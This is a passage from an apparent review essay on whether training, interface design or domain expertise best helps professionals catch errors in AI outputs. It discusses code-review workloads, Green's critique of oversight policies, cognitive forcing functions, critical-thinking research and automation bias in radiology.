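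Experienced professionals may be uncomfortable teaching with AI, even though they seem the easiest case for the integrated view because they already have the foundation. Chang and Day describe a supervisor who overhears a resident praising AI, sees him on his phone just before he presents a complicated patient, and worries that the AI knows more than she does. They advise her to admit that she isn't an expert and to learn alongside him. He can show her the tool while she points out what is wrong with its answer.

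This exchange works only if each of them knows something the other needs. She can judge his medical reasoning, but she may not be able to judge his answers about the tool's weaknesses. He may also be quick with prompts without having much AI literacy. Finding out whether a short course would fix this for either of them requires trials of AI-trained physicians rather than surveys of how confident people feel.

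Time is another problem. Hill estimates that the three questions take three minutes per presentation, so a team with twelve patients would need 36 minutes a day. Heslin warns that emergency departments leave little time for reflection, although she thinks brief exchanges may be feasible. Some teaching can happen in groups. *Beyond the Black Box* describes a 30-minute workshop in which medical residents try out AI on their own phones or laptops. It replaced one of their four journal club sessions, so it took little extra time, but nobody there questions residents about patients they are about to discharge.

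Some trainees have hardly any supervision. Tran, Schuwirth and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting apprenticeship*, write that trainee family doctors in Australia often work alone, especially in rural areas, and that the quality of their supervision varies. They suggest AI could help fill these gaps by giving feedback and prompting reflection. They also want educators familiar with AI to guide its use, but those are the people an isolated trainee is least likely to have. If AI replaces the supervisor, the trainee loses the independent check that makes early use safe.

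The method also depends on how supervisors acquired their own judgement. Most of today's senior doctors trained before language models existed, much as Bainbridge's automated plants relied on operators who had once run them by hand. Trainees who face years of DEFT-AI questions may become good supervisors themselves, but language models are too recent for anyone to have seen a generation trained this way train the next.

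Raka and colleagues don't want to take that chance. Although they build on DEFT-AI, they would have trainees write most notes themselves in the earliest stages and start editing AI notes only once this practice has built their clinical reasoning. They don't say when that point comes, so they face the same problem of setting a threshold as supporters of teaching foundations first.

Employers can make the shortage of supervisors worse. *How to Use AI Without Eroding Critical Thinking* (Tamisier-Fayard, Evgeniou and Fayard, 2026) warns that companies that cut entry-level jobs to save money may eventually run out of experienced middle managers. If a firm stops hiring juniors because AI does their work, its senior staff save the time they would have spent supervising juniors, but in fifteen years the firm may have nobody who can check the AI.

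## The case for relying on system design rather than training

Employers decide how many outputs each person has to check, what appears on the screen and who may overrule the machine. Supporters of the design-first view blame these decisions for most failed oversight. They argue that overseers let errors through because they have too much to check, because nothing on the screen helps them tell a bad output from a good one, or because they lack the power to act.

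Investigators in a trial of physicians using ChatGPT-4o similarly suspected that time pressure, financial incentives that reward efficiency over thoroughness, and fatigue on long shifts make automation bias worse, according to the trial registration reproduced by MedPath. Only records from a real workplace can show what happens to checking when the workload rises.

### When the work doubles

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 for engineers to use AI to double the number of code changes they merged each month. Colleagues normally review a change before it goes into the product, so the company's records show human oversight on a large scale. They cover 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes between January 2024 and April 2026.

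By the end, the company labelled about 90% of changes as AI-authored. The volume of changes had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load had roughly doubled. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

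The share of reviews with comments fell from 39% to 21%, but the volume tripled, so reviewers completed more than 1.5 times as many commented reviews as before. They were doing more careful work in total, not getting lazy, which fits a shortage of time better than a loss of skill. A course might have improved those three commented reviews a month, but it probably wouldn't have doubled their number.

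It is less clear that more bad code got through. Engineers didn't reverse a larger share of changes after merging them, and AI reviewers, which covered 84% of changes by the end, may have caught some of the problems people no longer looked for. But He and colleagues point out that many defects, outages and maintenance problems don't lead to reversals. They also studied a single company, and nobody assigned workloads at random. They recommend that companies set targets for how much code people review, and how thoroughly, alongside targets for output, and decide in advance which changes can skip human review.

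### Blame without power

A further problem in government offices is that the official who checks an algorithm's output rarely chose the algorithm. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement.

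Green argues that people can't reliably do the checking these policies require, and that the assurance of a human check makes it easier for governments to adopt algorithms they shouldn't use at all.

The policies that ask for "meaningful" oversight generally want overseers to have the authority to override the algorithm, to understand how it works, and to consider all the relevant information instead of depending on it. Green doubts that any of these will do enough:

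- Judges in the United States already have the authority to override risk scores. In several places they have often used it to detain defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing, and they have often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.
- Explanations of an algorithm's reasoning can make people trust it more even when its advice is wrong.
- Automation bias persists after training and after explicit instructions to verify the output. Green concludes from earlier research that training can reduce some aspects of it but can't eliminate it.

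The judges' overrides suggest that authority is necessary but not enough. A judge who detains more people regardless of their scores has changed the threshold between accepting and rejecting, as reviewer B did in the earlier example, but may be no better at spotting which scores are wrong.

Wisconsin's Supreme Court took a different view in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again. The court let judges use the scores in sentencing if they kept their discretion and received a list of concerns about the tool, which was in effect a brief lesson in AI literacy. Green objects that this guidance is contradictory, since the court praised the scores as reliable while warning that they might be wrong. He thinks that if the court doubted the tool's accuracy, it should have kept the scores from judges until the tool improved.

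Oversight policies also affect who takes the blame. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a clearly wrong facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, who called it "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". But the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more carefully. However, such software was known to be less accurate on Black faces, and the officers hadn't chosen to buy it or to use it in a city with a large Black population. More training for the officers would not have changed those choices.

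Green probably overstates how badly people do. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, people took correct advice more often than wrong advice, so they had some ability to tell the two apart, though not much. Green himself mentions an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors. He also argues that judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own. That is plausible for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again, but not for everything professionals check. For example, a lawyer can confirm that a case exists much faster than she can write the memo that cites it.

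### Green's alternative

Green proposes "institutional oversight", which puts the burden of proof on the agency before it adopts an algorithm for high-stakes decisions. He doesn't want the algorithm to run without a human.

The agency would start by writing a report on whether the algorithm should have any role. Some uses would be off limits however accurate the software was, and many critics put police facial recognition in this group. For the rest, the algorithm's role depends on how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. The algorithm can do most of the decision-making if little discretion is needed and it has passed rigorous tests. People should decide alone if the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. They should also decide alone in the mixed cases, unless research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions.

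An agency that wants people and software to work together would then have to test the combination. Green suggests starting with laboratory experiments on laypeople, which are quick and cheap, and then running experiments with the professionals who would use the system. The agency would keep monitoring the system after launch, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities. It would also publish the report, and it couldn't use the algorithm until the public or an elected body had approved it. Green's model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

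Training would still have a place in this scheme. An agency could propose a course for its caseworkers, but it would have to show that those who took it caught more of the algorithm's errors without rejecting more of its good advice. Few employers now have such evidence for their courses.

Laboratory tests could still give misleading results. A caseworker who has ten minutes for each case in an experiment may have two in the office, and the share of changes that the software company's reviewers commented on fell only as the volume grew. Monitoring after the launch is therefore at least as important as the experiments.

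Green supports the design-first view with reservations. He doubts that better interfaces could fully fix human oversight, for much the same reasons that he is sceptical of training. But he calls one kind of interface promising, in which people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's.

### Making people answer first

A "cognitive forcing function" is psychologists' term for a device that interrupts quick, habitual thinking at the moment of decision. Checklists and diagnostic time-outs are examples from medicine. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They cite research in which forcing functions improved clinical diagnosis more than educational strategies did. The case for relying on design rather than training needs evidence of this kind, which compares the two.

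The researchers showed people photographs of meals online and analysed the answers of 199 participants, who had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a similar-tasting replacement with less. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time. Two ordinary designs showed its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Of the three forcing designs, one made people answer first, one made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and one showed it only if they clicked a button. Another group worked without AI.

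When the AI was wrong, people with an ordinary design followed it 64% of the time in choosing which ingredient to remove, compared with 48% for people with a forcing design. Only 27% of people with a forcing design found the right ingredient in these cases, far more than the 8% with an ordinary design but far fewer than the 49% with no AI. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than having to wait.

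Forcing also made little difference to overall scores: people found the right ingredient on 57% of all questions with forcing and 56% with the ordinary designs. Since the AI was usually right, forcing probably made people miss about as many right answers when the AI's suggestion was good as it helped them find when the suggestion was bad. A hospital that adopts forcing therefore shouldn't expect better decisions overall.

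Participants also tended to do worse on the AI's errors with designs they liked and trusted more, so an employer who chooses software by asking staff what they prefer may pick one that leaves more of those errors uncorrected. When the whole answer had to be right, forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than it helped others, although both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient. Buçinca and colleagues therefore warn that such designs may give the most help to people who already have an advantage.

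Later studies have found similar trade-offs. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), 214 people did writing tasks in which they reviewed the AI's plan for the text. A design that targeted the plan's assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing mental effort, but participants found a design based on what-if questions more helpful. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) report that explanations, forcing functions and clickable sources had some success against overreliance in earlier research, but often made the tools harder to use. They built an interface that shows writers how closely their text resembles the AI's suggestion, but tried it with only four people.

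A design change that looks sensible may not help. Among the interventions in Raees and Papangelis's review, seven studies reported a positive effect on appropriate reliance, five a negative effect and six no clear effect.

### A traffic light from other models

Forcing makes people think harder but gives them no information about whether a particular output is wrong. A display can try to supply that information. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) is a randomised trial of one such display with 72 physicians. The physicians worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. In three of the cases, the researchers had planted a clinically significant error in the recommendation.

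The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw two cues. The first gave ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, to set realistic expectations. The second gave an accuracy score for the specific case, with a coloured traffic light, to show the physicians where to look harder. Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in marked the diagnostic reasoning against an expert scoring guide. The group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the real benefit could be anywhere from slight to substantial.

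All of these physicians had AI training. According to ClinicalTrialsFinder's copy of the registration, the trial required at least ten hours of instruction on ChatGPT or a similar model, including hands-on practice. The cues therefore provided a benefit that the training hadn't, which supports the design-first view, though the trial can't show whether they would have worked as well on physicians without the training. An earlier trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether planted errors would mislead physicians with AI training.

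The researchers set the traffic light by averaging ratings from three other language models. A physician who sees a red light might re-examine the case and find the error herself, or she might trust the light over ChatGPT. Both would raise her score, but by trusting the light she would be partly deferring to another machine. Researchers could tell which happened by making the light wrong in some cases and seeing whether physicians noticed.

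The light may also be less reliable in a clinic than it looked in the study, because the researchers planted the errors in ChatGPT's recommendations and there was no particular reason for the other three models to make the same ones. When a language model makes a mistake by itself, models trained on similar material may well make it too. The light would then be green, and the physician would see a wrong answer that appeared to be independently confirmed.

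### More on the screen, no better judgement

People seem to treat agreement between machines as confirmation, even when it isn't. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with some experience of used cars, none of them dealers, whether the prices in 16 advertisements were reasonable. Every participant saw an AI model's overall verdict, based on the photographs and the technical details. Some also saw the model's separate verdicts from the photographs alone and the details alone, some saw written explanations, some saw both additions, and some saw neither.

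Participants overrode 30.5% of the advice. They rejected correct advice in 20.8% of all cases and wrong advice in 9.7%, so an override was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to fix one. The overall verdict was right 75% of the time, so anyone who accepted all the advice without reading it would have been right more often than the average participant in every group.

| What participants saw | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | Correct decisions | d′ |
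|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 44% | 32% | 61.8% | 0.3 |
| Verdict and separate conclusions | 36% | 28% | 63.1% | 0.2 |
| Verdict and explanation | 40% | 28% | 63.9% | 0.3 |
| Verdict, separate conclusions and explanations | 35% | 23% | 66.9% | 0.4 |

The d′ values follow from the rejection rates, and differences this small could easily be due to chance. Participants with the fullest display scored five points higher on correct decisions, mostly because they followed the advice more often, including when it was wrong. This raised their scores because the AI was right more often than they were. With a worse AI, the same display could have lowered their scores.

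Showing people the separate conclusions made almost no difference when the conclusions conflicted. When they agreed, people rejected 25% of the wrong advice if they saw the conclusions and 37.5% if they did not. Agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right, because the researchers had chosen advertisements on which the AI was equally accurate whether or not its conclusions agreed. Both conclusions also came from the same model.

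Mishra and colleagues suggest adding a signal of how reliable the advice is in each case, which is roughly what the physicians' traffic light tried to provide. Their participants never learned whether their decisions were right, so they could not discover that agreement was worthless. Radiologists might also respond differently from people judging used cars. Even so, the experiment is a warning to hospitals that buy a more "transparent" system and expect their staff to catch more errors.

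### Someone still has to judge

Supporters of teaching foundations first can reasonably reply that a radiologist still has to know what a bleed looks like, even if a well-designed interface gives her time, directs her attention to the right scan and makes her commit to an answer. Reading the scan first gives her a standard for checking the software, but that standard is only as good as her reading. A trainee who can't read scans will commit to a guess, then either defend it against correct advice or drop it. Answering first might also help her learn to read scans, but that is a separate question.

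The same is true of warnings. A physician who sees a red light learns that a diagnosis may be wrong, but not what is wrong with it or what the patient has. If she can't work that out, she can only ignore the light, obey it or call someone who knows more. In the used-car experiment, people who knew more about cars were more likely to override the AI when it was wrong, even though every group saw its advice on a screen the researchers had carefully designed.

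Supporters of the design-first view can accept most of this. They only have to claim that most employers would now gain more by changing the work than by adding another course, not that an ignorant overseer with a good screen would do well. That claim is more plausible for a department of experienced radiologists with more scans than they can read carefully than for a class of first-year students. It is also plausible when overseers have no power to reject an output, since they couldn't act on better judgement.

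These experiments can't show whether design or training is the better investment in general, because they vary the design but not the training. All the physicians who saw the traffic light or served as controls had taken an AI course, while the people judging meals and cars had little more than instructions and some practice. A hospital could compare the two by randomly assigning staff to a course, a new display, both or neither. It would then give everyone the same mix of right and wrong outputs, at the pace of a normal shift.

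## Can critical thinking be taught as a general skill?

A hospital that wants to test a course against a new display has to decide what the course will teach. If critical thinking is one general skill, the same lessons could serve radiologists, caseworkers and lawyers, and a university could teach them before students choose a profession. But if people can think critically only within a subject they know, a general course would have nothing to teach, and domain education would have to come first.

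### Ennis, McPeck and Willingham

Philosophers of education argued about this in the 1980s. Robert Ennis held that some principles of good reasoning apply in almost any field. For example, a conflict of interest is a reason to doubt a source, whether the source is a drug company or a witness in court. He thought people could learn such principles explicitly and transfer them to new subjects, given enough practice and some knowledge of each subject.

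In his 1981 book *Critical Thinking and Education*, John McPeck objected that thinking is always about something. What counts as a good reason differs between chemistry, history and law. He suspected that any principle general enough to apply in every field would be too obvious to help much.

Ennis accepted that people need to know a subject to reason well about it, so the practical disagreement is over how much general skill adds. A radiologist who remembers his principle may ask who paid for the study in a software supplier's brochure, but the principle won't help her decide whether a bright patch on a scan is blood or calcium.

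The cognitive psychologist Daniel Willingham, in *Critical Thinking*, comes closer to McPeck's view. He argues that the processes of thinking are intertwined with knowledge of the subject. A student who is often reminded to look at an issue from several perspectives will learn that he should, but he can't do so if he knows little about the issue.

People also tend to remember a problem together with its subject matter. A student who has learned to ask for a comparison group in a drug trial may not notice that a tutoring company's advertisement lacks one, because the advertisement doesn't remind him of a drug trial.

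In *How to teach critical thinking* (2019), a paper for the education department of New South Wales, Willingham finds plenty of evidence that teaching critical thinking explicitly works, but mixed evidence that the skills carry over from one problem to another. People who oversee automated systems need the skills to carry over, because the next error they face may look nothing like the exercises in their course.

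### A training day for teachers

In 2026 the National Academy for AI Instruction ran a training day in Manhattan on critical thinking and AI for dozens of New York City teachers. The American Federation of Teachers, a union, launched the academy with backing from Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to a reporter for the education news site Chalkbeat who attended, the teachers practised prompting a chatbot and assessing its accuracy, and learned about classroom methods such as Socratic discussion and peer tutoring.

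The reporter thought the training largely left out the idea that critical thinking depends on knowing the content of maths, history or science. Students can look up some missing facts, but if they do it too often they lose track of the new information. One of the academy's instructors replied that the training didn't stress knowledge because teachers already know they have to teach their subjects. A computer science teacher who attended had also raised the point, and later told the reporter that people have to know enough to recognise when an answer is nonsense.

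The instructor's reply is reasonable for people who already have the knowledge. Experienced radiologists could also skip the anatomy. The reply is less reassuring if teachers then cut content from their own classes to make room for thinking skills. The union's president, Randi Weingarten, told the reporter that some facts in the social studies curriculum might have to be dropped so that pupils could research a local issue and lobby politicians about it.

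### What teaching achieves on average

*Strategies for Teaching Students to Think Critically*, a 2015 meta-analysis by Abrami, Bernard and colleagues, pooled 341 effects from studies that compared students who received critical thinking instruction with students who didn't. All the studies used standardised tests of critical thinking. On average, students who received the instruction scored 0.30 standard deviations higher (g = 0.30), so the average student in that group scored higher than about 62% of those who didn't receive it.

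Weak research designs don't seem to explain much of this. Clearing House Unterricht's *Critical Thinking as an Instructional Goal* (2023), a German review for teachers, lists effects from an earlier stage of the analysis by research design. The effect was 0.39 in studies that tested a single group before and after a course, 0.33 in studies with a comparison group but no random assignment, and 0.30 in randomised experiments.

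Abrami and colleagues found that dialogue, work on authentic problems, and mentoring all helped. According to Clearing House Unterricht, programmes that combined the three had an average effect size of 0.57, which would put the average student above about 72% of those without instruction. Teacher-led discussions worked better than other kinds of dialogue, according to a summary by TIE, a publication for international school teachers. Among the authentic activities, applied problem solving and role-playing worked best.

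A supervisor who questions a trainee about a real patient, as in DEFT-AI, uses all three methods. The meta-analysis predates chatbots and can't show that DEFT-AI works, but it gives supporters of the integrated view more reason to expect benefits from supervised cases than from lectures.

These results count against the strongest version of McPeck's view, because Abrami and colleagues found effective ways to teach both generic and content-specific skills. But TIE reports a larger average effect when teachers taught critical thinking within a subject than when they taught it as a generic skill. The comparison between methods is less secure than the overall average, because nobody randomly assigned schools to methods. Programmes with mentoring, for example, may have had more money or keener teachers.

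A separate meta-analysis, *Does College Teach Critical Thinking?* (2016), found that students' critical thinking improves substantially over a normal college education, but that curriculum-wide efforts to improve it don't necessarily add long-term gains. Ordinary study of a subject may therefore provide much of the benefit expected from a special programme. Some of the improvement may also come from students growing older.

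### A racing team and two graphs

People taking a critical thinking test know they should think critically, but overseers usually get no such reminder at work. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tested whether training to reduce confirmation bias works without a reminder. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes.

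Students at HEC Paris, a French business school, spent 80 to 100 minutes playing a detective game about a missing neighbour. After each level, experts explained several biases, and players got feedback on their own choices and practised on new problems. The students also solved a case about a motor racing team in an ordinary class, before or after they played the game. Nobody told them the case was connected to the game.

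Students had to decide whether a racing team should race on a cold day despite a history of engine failures. One graph showed the temperatures at which engines had failed, with no clear pattern. Another showed the temperatures of the races without failures. Only students who compared the two graphs could see that the engine was almost certain to fail in the cold. The case was modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger.

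Of the 108 students who hadn't yet played the game, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 who had, a relative fall of about 19%. The journal article gives the fall as 29%, but the publisher's online abstract gives 19%, which matches these percentages. Students who had played at least six weeks earlier raced slightly more often than those who had played within the previous 11 days, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

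The students chose their own training dates, so better decision-makers may have signed up earlier. Sellier and colleagues checked this by looking only at students who played within three days before or after the case. The gap was larger among these students, at 48.0% against 72.7%. This makes self-selection a less likely explanation, though random assignment would have been better.

A more serious problem for anyone who trains overseers is that withdrawing was the right answer for every student, so the game may have worked just by making them more cautious, as reviewer B's course did. The trained students did feel less confident in their decisions, but the researchers found that confidence didn't explain the effect.

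The case also required little specialist knowledge, since all the evidence was in two graphs that business students could read. So the experiment suggests that a habit of looking for contrary evidence can carry over from a detective game to a business decision when people can understand that evidence, although most of the trained students still got the case wrong.

### Intelligence analysts and their matrix

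Intelligence agencies have tried turning critical thinking into step-by-step procedures. In the "analysis of competing hypotheses" (ACH), an analyst lists every possible explanation and every piece of evidence in a matrix. She marks whether each piece is consistent with each explanation, sets aside evidence that doesn't distinguish between the explanations, and chooses the explanation with the least evidence against it. American and British government handbooks include the technique.

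*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports a test of this technique, known as ACH, on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation, who had about 14 months' experience on average. The researchers randomly chose half to receive a half-day of ACH training before the test and trained the others afterwards.

The analysts had to judge which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics, such as language, were in each. Bayes' theorem, the mathematical rule for combining such information, gave a 46% chance that he belonged to the Conda tribe. The largest tribe, the Dengo, came second with 31%.

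| | Trained in ACH | Not trained |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Considered how well each piece of evidence distinguished the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

Guessing at random would have given about 6 correct answers in each group. The training changed how people worked, but there is no sign that it made them more accurate. ACH has no step for considering population shares. Most of the trained analysts ignored them, while about half of the others used them. The procedure may have replaced something useful that people would otherwise have done.

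With 25 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. It also tested ACH as analysts actually use it, since only 5 of the trained analysts followed the rule of counting only the evidence against each tribe. A companion paper, *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018), analysed the probabilities the analysts gave and found that those from ACH-trained analysts were less coherent and marginally less accurate. This isn't independent confirmation, because both papers use the same experiment.

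Dhami and colleagues suggest alternatives to ACH, including training games like the one Sellier and colleagues used. That game gave students personal feedback on several types of problem, while the ACH course taught one procedure. This may explain why only the game seemed to help, but the studies used tests that were too different to confirm it.

The result gives hospitals a reason to be wary of checklists meant to produce critical thinking. If a form makes a radiologist list evidence for and against the software's mark on an image, she might neglect what she knows about how rare a condition is in similar patients.

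### Historians who couldn't judge websites

*Lateral Reading* (Wineburg and McGrew, 2017) tested whether people trained to evaluate sources are good at evaluating websites. They should be if critical thinking comes only with domain expertise. The participants were 10 historians with PhDs, 10 professional fact-checkers and 25 first-year Stanford students. They thought aloud as they judged live websites and searched for information, and they could use anything on the internet.

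In one task they compared articles about bullying from two organisations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics has about 64,000 members and publishes the field's leading journal. The American College of Pediatricians, which has an estimated 200 to 500 members, broke away from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. Its website looks like that of a neutral medical body.

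All 10 fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable. Five of the historians wavered, and 60% of the students preferred the College. Seven historians commented on the references at the bottom of the College's article, and several took these as a sign that they could trust the article.

The fact-checkers left the College's page after 32 seconds on average and opened new browser tabs to find out who was behind it, a practice Wineburg and McGrew call "lateral reading". One left after eight seconds, read about the College elsewhere and then returned to the article. He now recognised that its advice against singling out any group of pupils was aimed at programmes for gay students, and said he would never have known this from the article alone.

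Another task used a website about the minimum wage that claimed to present nonpartisan research. A public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels had created the site. Every fact-checker discovered the firm's role, as did six of the historians and 40% of the students. One historian tried to search for information about the site but typed its name badly. All the results came from the organisation itself, so she gave up and went back to reading its research.

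In the last task that Wineburg and McGrew describe, participants had to find out who paid for a lawsuit about teachers' job security. The students were the fastest, but many relied on partisan websites. The fact-checkers took longest because they looked through the search results before clicking and confirmed the answer elsewhere. One historian went to the original court document, as historians are trained to do, and spent nearly three minutes there, but it never mentioned the funder.

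| Average score | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the College's site (0 to 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Judging the Academy's site (0 to 2) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Minimum wage site, before a hint (0 to 4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Who paid for the lawsuit (0 to 4) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

The bullying task is a better test than the racing case of whether people can tell trustworthy sites from misleading ones, because it included one of each. The fact-checkers got full marks on both, so they weren't just suspicious of everything.

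Both sides of the old dispute can cite this study. The fact-checkers judged sites about children's health, wages and a lawsuit without being experts in any of them, which looks like the general skill Ennis had in mind. But Wineburg and McGrew attribute the fact-checkers' success partly to detailed knowledge of news sources, search engines and the tricks people use to rank highly in search results. McPeck could reply that the fact-checkers were experts in online information.

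The historians' expertise came from print archives and didn't transfer to judging websites, although two of the ten worked much like the fact-checkers. None of the tasks was about history, so the study doesn't show whether historians would misjudge a page about their own period, or how often experts follow bad AI advice in their own field. Wineburg and McGrew warn that their groups were small and that other websites might have given different results.

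Students can learn some of this skill. An American college taught lateral reading to 136 students in its civics course, while 94 others took the usual version. Afterwards, the students who had learned the method were more likely to use it and to evaluate online content correctly. The same instructors taught both groups, but the college didn't assign students to the groups at random.

Lateral reading works less well on some AI output. The Digital Inquiry Group, an education organisation, has a lesson called *AI Chatbot Claims* in which students use lateral reading on a chatbot's answers. But when software marks a bleed on a new patient's scan, no website can confirm it. The radiologist has to look at the scan, ask a colleague or order another test.

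### Critical thinking and AI output

Researchers have started to study critical thinking and AI together, but *Pilot Study on Generative AI and Critical Thinking in Higher Education Classrooms* (2025) describes the classroom research as limited in volume and design. The recent studies below give only indirect evidence on whether teaching critical thinking helps people catch AI errors.

OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) reports a randomised experiment with more than 1,000 students, run by Bocconi University in collaboration with OpenAI's economists. Access to ChatGPT made students' work better and more coherent, and an exercise in causal reasoning improved it in separate, complementary ways. This is encouraging for teaching AI tools and judgement together. But OpenAI describes only the quality of the students' work, and students can write better assignments without getting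 better at spotting ChatGPT's mistakes.

*Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which students in a research methods and statistics course used a chatbot designed to question them Socratically. Their scores on a standardised critical thinking test didn't improve. A pilot could easily miss an effect as small as the average in Abrami's meta-analysis, since a trial comparing two groups needs about 175 students in each to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

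Although the chatbot asked good questions, students most often used it to confirm what they already thought, and seldom challenged it. The pilot didn't include a separate assessment of how well they criticised the chatbot's answers, and its designers now want to add direct teaching and practice in evaluating AI output.

*Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) presents a questionnaire that measures how critically people use AI. People with higher scores judged the truth of AI-generated statements more accurately in a fact-checking task, and said they checked more often and in more ways. These are correlations, so they don't show that teaching people to be more critical would make them more accurate. People with high scores may also know more about the topics or have more patience.

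In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), people answered more accurately when a language model's explanation was correct, and wrong explanations often led them into error. The explanation's length made no reliable difference. People's reasoning thus depended heavily on what the model told them, which is a problem for any course that teaches reasoning and assumes people will apply it unprompted.

### Which parts of judgement are general?

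A general course could plausibly teach a caseworker who receives an AI summary of a family's file to ask what would show that the summary is wrong, and to open the original documents before relying on it. It could also teach her some statistics, such as why a warning about a rare event is often a false alarm. None of this requires much knowledge of child protection, and the evidence from the detective game and lateral reading suggests that people can learn similar habits fairly quickly.

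Other parts of her judgement probably need domain education. If the summary leaves out that a child has stopped attending school, she will notice the omission only if she knows that attendance matters. She also needs to know which explanations for an injury are plausible. Wineburg and McGrew mention a study in which people who knew more about cars caught more errors in Wikipedia articles about car engines.

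Supporters of teaching foundations first can therefore put a short general course at the start of a degree, but it can't be the whole foundation. Teaching critical thinking within a subject has a larger average effect, which is a reason to use examples from the students' own field from the beginning. A hospital with two free afternoons for training needs a general course less, because its radiologists already know their field. It could use part of that time to have them practice looking for contrary evidence on real scans, with feedback on their own errors. Any courses about AI itself would have to fit into the same two afternoons.

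## Does expertise protect against wrong outputs?

People who favor teaching foundations before AI tools predict that the more someone knows about a field, the more of a system's errors they will catch. Researchers have tested this mostly in medicine, by giving wrong advice to people with different amounts of training and seeing who follows it.

### Twenty-seven radiologists

In the best-known test, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of breast findings that helps doctors choose the next step. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each one. It was right for all of the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

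| Readers | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestions were right. When they were wrong, the very experienced readers did more than twice as well as the inexperienced ones, but still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. The five very experienced readers averaged over 15 years of experience, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the journal's publisher. The moderately experienced readers did barely better than the inexperienced ones, so this protection may take a long time to develop.

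The researchers made up the suggestions and let the radiologists believe that a new AI product had produced them. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, points out that 12 errors in 40 cases is far more than systems in clinical use make, and that no patient depended on the readings. The experiment therefore shows that radiologists can be misled, but not how often this happens in routine screening. It isn't clear whether the real problem is smaller or larger, because frequent errors give radiologists more reason to become suspicious than they would have in a clinic, but ten right suggestions in a row encourage trust.

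The table also compares mammograms that came with good advice to mammograms that came with bad advice, so it doesn't show how radiologists would have done with no advice. If the 12 mammograms with bad advice happened to be harder, the radiologists would have got some of them wrong even without it.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, on 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. On some scans, the AI had marked something harmless. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable 63.3% of the time without the AI, but only 23.3% with it. Moderately experienced readers dropped from 60% to 46.7%, and very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%.

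Without the AI, the three groups were about equally good at recognising normal vessels on these scans, but the software's marks didn't change the most experienced readers' minds. With only 30 ratings per group, this could be partly luck. These readers may also have ignored every mark, right or wrong.

### Early and late in training

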